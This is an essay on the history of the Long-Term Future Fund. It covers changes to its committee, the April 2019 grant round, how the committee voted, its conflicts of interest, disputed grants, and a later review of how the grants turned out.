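### The committee since 2018

Fallshaw left after less than a year, and Wage succeeded him as chair. CEA announced these changes in July 2019 in *Changes to EA Funds management teams (June 2019)*. Zhu left early in 2020. Later that year the fund added Adam Gleave, a doctoral student in technical AI safety at Berkeley, and Asya Bergal, a researcher at AI Impacts, which studies how AI is likely to develop. Vollmer moved from adviser to head of EA Funds.

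In March 2021 EA Funds replaced its informal appointments with two-year terms and chose managers based on work tests, references and experience. Vollmer and Deere announced that Bergal would chair the Long-Term Future Fund, with Habryka and Gleave as the other permanent members. Toner was no longer on the team and Wage became an adviser. Gooen, one of the committee's first grantees, joined as a guest manager for that spring's round.

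EA Funds had said it preferred managers who did not control a large budget elsewhere, but Bergal had just accepted a job at Open Philanthropy. EA Funds thought the benefits outweighed the drawbacks. In 2023 EA Funds decided it needed more separation from Open Philanthropy, and Bergal planned to step down as chair. Caleb Parikh, who led EA Funds, took over the fund temporarily while it looked for a successor, according to Manifund, a funding platform.

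Parikh was still in charge when the fund announced its closure on 11 August 2026 (EA Forum, *Transformative AI Fund*, 2026). Habryka was the only one of the original five still on the team. By then, according to EA Funds, the fund had made more than 820 grants worth just under $35 million.

Parikh wrote in *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* that he and the other managers of the Long-Term Future Fund had found work that seemed more valuable to them than making grants. The fund had largely relied on part-time grantmakers who spent most of their time on the kind of work they wanted to support. Its successor at EA Funds, the Transformative AI Fund, has a full-time team under Lowe Lundin. The outgoing managers kept control of about $2.8 million of the remaining balance, to distribute to existing applicants and other long-term projects, and set aside about $0.9 million to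 start the new fund.

Parikh chose not to pass on the old name because he thought the fund's record mostly reflected the judgement of particular people, and a new team had not yet earned the fund's reputation. In 2018, by contrast, CEA gave five new managers the name of a fund whose record was entirely Beckstead's.

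## The April 2019 report and how the grants turned out

The committee's second round was about nine times the size of its first. The committee took applications for a month early in 2019, then reopened them for another two weeks after an unexpected donation of about $715,000. Nearly 100 people and organisations applied. The Long-Term Future Fund's *April 2019* (2019) lists 23 recommendations worth $923,150. CEA paid 21 of them, worth $875,150.

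| Kind of grant | Number paid | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Established organisations (CFAR $150,000, MIRI $50,000, Ought $50,000) | 3 | $250,000 |
| Research by individuals | 8 | $260,000 |
| Forecasting platforms and tools | 3 | $167,000 |
| Training, events, video and community projects | 7 | $198,150 |
| Total | 21 | $875,150 |

The three established organisations received 29% of the money, well below the half or more that members had forecast in December. Small projects received $625,150, two and a half times what the committee had wanted to give the small projects that applied in November. The new donation alone would have covered about four-fifths of the round.

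### How the committee voted

Habryka (2019) explained in *Long-Term Future Fund*, the EA Forum copy of the report, that each member first scored the applications from −5 to +5, mostly independently, and abstained where they had a conflict of interest. The two advisers, Beckstead and Vollmer, could also score them. The members then held video calls about every application that at least one person supported, contacted references and some applicants, and revised their scores. Almost every grant ended up with at least two fairly strong supporters.

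Some members disliked the result because the highest totals went to projects that everyone thought vaguely good but nobody was necessarily excited about, a weakness approval voting shares. Halfway through the review, the committee tried another method. Each member could allocate 15% of the budget largely at their own discretion, unless a colleague vetoed the grant. Members also suggested how to spend 45% of the budget, and the committee added up those suggestions until the money ran out. If all five had used their full 15%, they would have committed three-quarters of the budget without needing a colleague's active support.

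The committee adopted the second method, but this only added one grant and removed another. The members had already spent weeks discussing the applications, so the comparison is weak evidence of how the two methods would differ if a committee started from scratch.

### Signed reasons and published doubts

In the summer of 2018, Beckstead had given one general reason for a round of similar size. The April report instead had a separate write-up for each grant, usually signed by the member most enthusiastic about it. Toner wrote one, Zhu three, Wage four and Habryka the other 15. The write-ups varied greatly in length. Wage explained a $26,250 grant for a biosecurity summit in two sentences, while Habryka wrote several pages on CFAR.

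Habryka thought funders in the EA community gave too little feedback, both to the people they supported and to those they turned down. He tried to give the reasons that had actually persuaded him, even where another argument would have been easier to defend in public, and he listed his main hesitations. He admitted, for example, that he was least confident about a $10,000 grant for Orpheus Lummis to study AI safety, and that he would have talked to Lummis first if he'd had slightly more time.

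Habryka recommended $30,000 for Alex Turner, a third-year doctoral student in computer science who wanted to spend less time teaching and more on AI alignment. Turner was working on how to measure an AI system's impact on its surroundings, so that, for example, a system built to make paperclips could be limited to a few thousand of them. In his write-up, Habryka admired Turner for reviewing mathematics textbooks in public, starting on open problems before finishing the standard background reading, and asking for criticism early. But he thought that research on impact measures was very unlikely to make much progress on the core problems of alignment. He recommended the grant because other researchers he trusted were excited about the work, and said that without their enthusiasm he would probably have recommended less or nothing.

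This departed from the "model-driven granting" Habryka had described in December. In Turner's case, he did not trust his own model enough to rely on it. A reader who saw only the grant would have assumed that the fund endorsed impact measures, but Habryka explicitly denied this.

CFAR received the largest grant of the round, though Habryka gave many reasons to oppose it. He believed that its introductory workshops had taught good habits of reasoning, made some participants much more effective and drawn people into work on existential risk. But the founders and many other early employees had left, the remaining staff seemed less interested in those workshops, and CFAR was struggling to attract talented people. He also thought the current staff cared less about finding the truth and more about personal productivity.

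The deciding factor was CFAR's shortage of money. It had cancelled its autumn fundraiser because it believed it had made serious mistakes with a panel it had set up to handle community disputes, and it wanted to investigate those mistakes before asking for donations. Habryka agreed with this decision but thought CFAR might have to lay off much of its staff without a grant. The $150,000 was meant to keep CFAR going until the next grant round, by which time he planned to understand the organization better.

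One commenter asked why the committee had not given less, or attached conditions. Habryka replied that outsiders often misjudge what an organisation can easily change, and that conditions encourage the recipient to do the minimum and to be less open. He preferred to give without conditions and say what would persuade him to give again. His argument is reasonable, but giving this way left the fund with little influence over the problems he had described. In the following round, the committee recommended more money for CFAR, again without requiring changes.

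### Grants to people the managers knew

Zhu recommended $30,000 each for three independent researchers, Nikhil Kunapuli, Anand Srinivasan and David Girardo. In each case he cited their promising research directions and wrote that he learned a lot about AI safety whenever they talked. Zhu had co-founded a software company with Srinivasan, which he mentioned as part of Srinivasan's work history but did not discuss as a conflict of interest. He said MIRI researchers would assess the quality of all three men's work.

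Habryka was more explicit about his own ties. He was the main advocate of a $20,000 grant to Connor Flexman, who lived in the same group house, and acknowledged that he had seen no concrete, externally verifiable evidence of Flexman's competence. He relied partly on a strong recommendation from John Salvatier, the researcher Flexman would work with. In a note added after the report first appeared, he also disclosed that he was technically a CFAR employee because CFAR provided administrative support to LessWrong.

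These disclosures let readers give the recommendations less weight, but the conflicts of interest remained. Members were supposed to abstain from scoring grants where they had a conflict, but they could evidently still argue for those grants and write the public justification. The MIRI write-up did not mention Fallshaw's connection to the organization.

The wider complaint was about applicants whom no committee member knew. Asked why the committee had rejected applications, Habryka said some plans had seemed good, but assessing the people behind them would have taken him too much time. This probably explained why so many grants went to people the members had dealt with before. One commenter called this understandable but very unfortunate. Another thought EA Funds should not appoint managers who lacked the time to vet strangers, and suggested judging proposals without knowing who had written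 them.

Habryka replied that he had never dealt directly with about six of the grantees he had written about. He also considered recommendations from people he trusted and applicants' public writing. He thought that funding strangers based only on their applications would do more harm than good on average, because most projects depend on the skill of the person running them. Checking each stranger properly would take 5 to 10 hours. If the committee had first screened out half of the 100 applications, checking the other 50 would have taken 250 to 500 hours, or about a month of full-time work for two people.

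The commenter answered that two people working for a month did not seem excessive for giving away nearly $1 million. Habryka pointed out that Open Philanthropy and other funders gave away more money per employee than that staffing level would allow. That comparison suggests the committee was not unusually careless, but it doesn't help an applicant without contacts. Another reader proposed spending about 5% of the fund on staff, or about $44,000 for this round. Habryka was open to hiring someone part time but was unsure who would manage them.

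In a later discussion, *Could the Fund managers explain how they manage conflicts of interest*, a rejected applicant admitted to putting little effort into their application, but also said they had no references because they knew few people in the research community.

The committee also turned down some applicants for requesting less than its $10,000 minimum. Habryka defended the minimum by estimating that each grant cost CEA about $2,000 in staff time. One commenter objected that a $5,000 grant might do $50,000 worth of good, which would easily justify that cost, and proposed that the committee drop the minimum and instead count $2,000 against every application. This would have been the better rule, since a minimum also encourages people to ask for more than they need.

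### The Harry Potter books

The fiercest argument was over $28,000 for Mikhail Yagudin to give students copies of *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a long fan novel in which Harry approaches magic as a scientist would. Its author, Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founded MIRI. The books would go to about 650 participants in the 2019 European Girls' Mathematical Olympiad and the 2020 International Mathematical Olympiad, at about $43 per participant.

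Habryka argued that the novel teaches scientific thinking unusually well, and that olympiad contestants are very able and still young enough to change their plans. Many leading people in the community had joined it through the book, including some of the round's grantees and committee members. He considered the team the weakest part of the case for the grant, because he did not know Yagudin and had no strong endorsement of him.

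A critic called Morgan replied that the grant felt right to its supporters but lacked evidence. Morgan argued that a book on effective altruism would be a cheaper and more relevant way to recruit students to the movement, and that a link to a talk by the philosopher Peter Singer would be free. Morgan also thought these students hardly needed to be taught reasoning, another possible aim of the grant. Morgan was troubled that Yagudin seemed to have promised the books before he had the money, and expected the grant to put newcomers off the movement.

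Yagudin explained that he had only asked the organisers whether they would like the books as prizes if he found a sponsor, and had promised nothing. They were willing partly because they had read the novel. Kulveit, who had received one of the November grants, thought that nobody should try to persuade olympiad contestants to join the EA community, and preferred a book about how to think. Habryka agreed that recruiting school students would be wrong. He had taken part in events that tried to teach reasoning skills to olympiad winners, and was confident that the winners lacked some of the skills the novel teaches.

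These replies addressed the supposed promise and the complaint about recruitment, but not the lack of evidence. Habryka's main evidence came from people who joined the community after reading the book. He also noted that hundreds of thousands of people had read it, and the great majority clearly did not go on to work on the long-term future. Olympiad contestants might respond more often than other readers, but nobody in the discussion had data on this.

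### The two grants CEA did not pay

CEA did not fund the novels or pay a $20,000 grant to Lauren Lee. A private donor paid for the novels while CEA was still deciding.

Lee had taught at CFAR for about two years and burnt out. She wanted to spend a year recovering, writing and testing ways to help other people avoid burnout. Habryka supported the grant partly because EA organisations paid too little for their employees to save for such a period, though one commenter called it a sinecure for a member of the community. CEA found that the request did not meet the legal requirements for grants to individuals. The committee recommended a revised version in the next round, but CEA declined that too because it considered the work outside the fund's historical scope. A private donor who knew about the application then funded the work.

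CEA went beyond a legal check when it refused Lee's grant a second time. It judged what the fund was for and overruled a committee that had recommended the project twice. CEA could therefore limit the kinds of work the committee supported as well as block unlawful payments. It used that power sparingly in this round, since the two unpaid grants made up only 5% of the money recommended and CEA approved several others that readers had criticised. The effect was also limited because private donors helped both projects go ahead without the fund's money.

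### Whether openness would last

One commenter ridiculed several grants, including "$39,000 to make unsuccessful youtube videos", a reference to Robert Miles, who makes videos explaining AI alignment. Others objected to the tone. One reader found the report more informative than a typical GiveWell report and worried that, if Habryka had to defend every write-up against rude or trivial criticism, nobody would write such reports again. Another feared that harsh comments would make managers harder to recruit and quicker to resign.

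Habryka was less concerned. He wanted people to feel able to share their first reactions as long as they did not present them as final judgments, and he later said he was quite happy with how the discussion went. He also offered public feedback to any rejected applicant who asked for it in the comments.

Several accepted. The founder of the EA Hotel, which gave people free lodging in Blackpool while they worked on EA projects, received a long list of strengths and worries. One worry was that the hotel had sought press attention. The founder replied that reporters had turned up uninvited, and Habryka largely withdrew the point and said he would probably support a grant in the next round. Jeffrey Ladish had asked for money to study how civilisation might recover from a collapse, and Habryka listed the questions he would need answered before he became enthusiastic. Ladish spent a couple of months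 on the subject anyway, concluded that governments would have to do most of the useful preparation, and moved on to other work.

### What became of the grants

When a reader asked how the committee would follow up on its grants, Habryka said its members lacked the time to do so systematically. He expected to review past work when grantees applied again. This would have missed many failed projects, since people whose projects fail are less likely to reapply.

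The first broad check on the grants came from outside the fund, about two years after the April 2019 round. Nuño Sempere's *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees* (2021) covered that round and the November 2018 one. Ozzie Gooen, who had received money in both rounds, suggested the project. Sempere left out five grants worth $195,000 because of perceived conflicts of interest and sorted the other 23 by how well they had done.

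| Outcome | Grants | Share of grants | Money | Share of money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beat expectations | 6 | 26% | $178,500 | 22% |
| Met expectations | 5 | 22% | $147,250 | 18% |
| Fell short of hopes | 3 | 13% | $80,000 | 10% |
| Failed | 3 | 13% | $110,000 | 14% |
| Too little known to judge | 6 | 26% | $287,900 | 36% |
| Total | 23 | 100% | $803,650 | 100% |

Eleven of the 23 grants, or 48%, met or beat expectations. They account for about 41% of the money. Sempere wrote of a success rate of "30 to 40%", which is lower than the share of grants in his table and only roughly matches the share of money. He could find little about six of the grants. The success rate across all 23 would stay at 48% if those six all failed and rise to 74% if they all succeeded. Among the 17 grants he could judge, it is 65%.

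He assessed 23 grants and excluded five. Together these make 28, the number the committee recommended over the two rounds, so he seems to have counted the two that private donors paid for. His figures for the 28 grants add up to $20,000 less than the committee recommended, and he does not explain the difference.

Sempere published his reasoning for only two grants, because he did not want to embarrass people whose risky projects had failed. One was the grant to Miles, whose videos had averaged about 20,000 views when Habryka recommended him. The nine he made over the next two years averaged 107,000. Sempere rated the grant more successful than expected, although he could not tell whether the videos had led anyone to become a researcher or donor.

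The other grant was $50,000 for Kocherga, a community centre in Moscow for people interested in rationality and effective altruism. Habryka had described it as financially self-sustaining. Its organiser, Vyacheslav Matyuhin, told Sempere that the grant had kept it running until 2020, and that it then became independent and moved its events online, where they drew 100 to 120 registrations a week. Sempere, relying largely on Matyuhin's account, judged the grant to be as successful as expected.

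For most grants, Sempere only briefly searched Google, LessWrong and the EA Forum, which favours people who publish online. When he followed up on some grantees he had found little about, he learned that they had produced work that was unpublished or hard to find. All the ratings are his judgement alone, and readers cannot check them, apart from the two examples.

The meaning of "expected" is also unclear. The committee had published few testable predictions, so Sempere had to decide for himself what a reasonable person would have hoped for. A success rate is also a poor measure of a fund that backs long shots, because one outstanding project can justify many failures. Sempere himself suggested that his somewhat disappointing figure might mean the committee had taken about the right amount of risk. He didn't compare the grants with Beckstead's, so his results can't show whether the committee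 chose better.

Sempere also noticed that grantees seemed to do significantly better when they had already done the kind of work they wanted funded. This supports Habryka's reliance on people's records, but it isn't a reason to fund acquaintances, since strangers can have records too.

### Later reports

Members kept signing their write-ups in the next round, when the fund paid 13 grants worth $415,697 (Long-Term Future Fund, *August 2019*, 2019). But for the November 2019 grants, Habryka gave only short explanations (*Long-Term Future Fund*, 2020). He said that internal restructuring, discussions about the fund's scope and joint fundraising had left the committee too little time, and he promised fuller reasons within a few weeks.

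Habryka had still not published them by the following round. In the Long-Term Future Fund's *April 2020* report (2020), he blamed the pandemic for the delay and warned that his new write-ups were somewhat less detailed than before. He had decided to spend less time on the fund because he had become less excited about how much good it could do with more money and effort. He had written 15 of the 23 explanations in April 2019, so the reports became shorter once he had less time for them.
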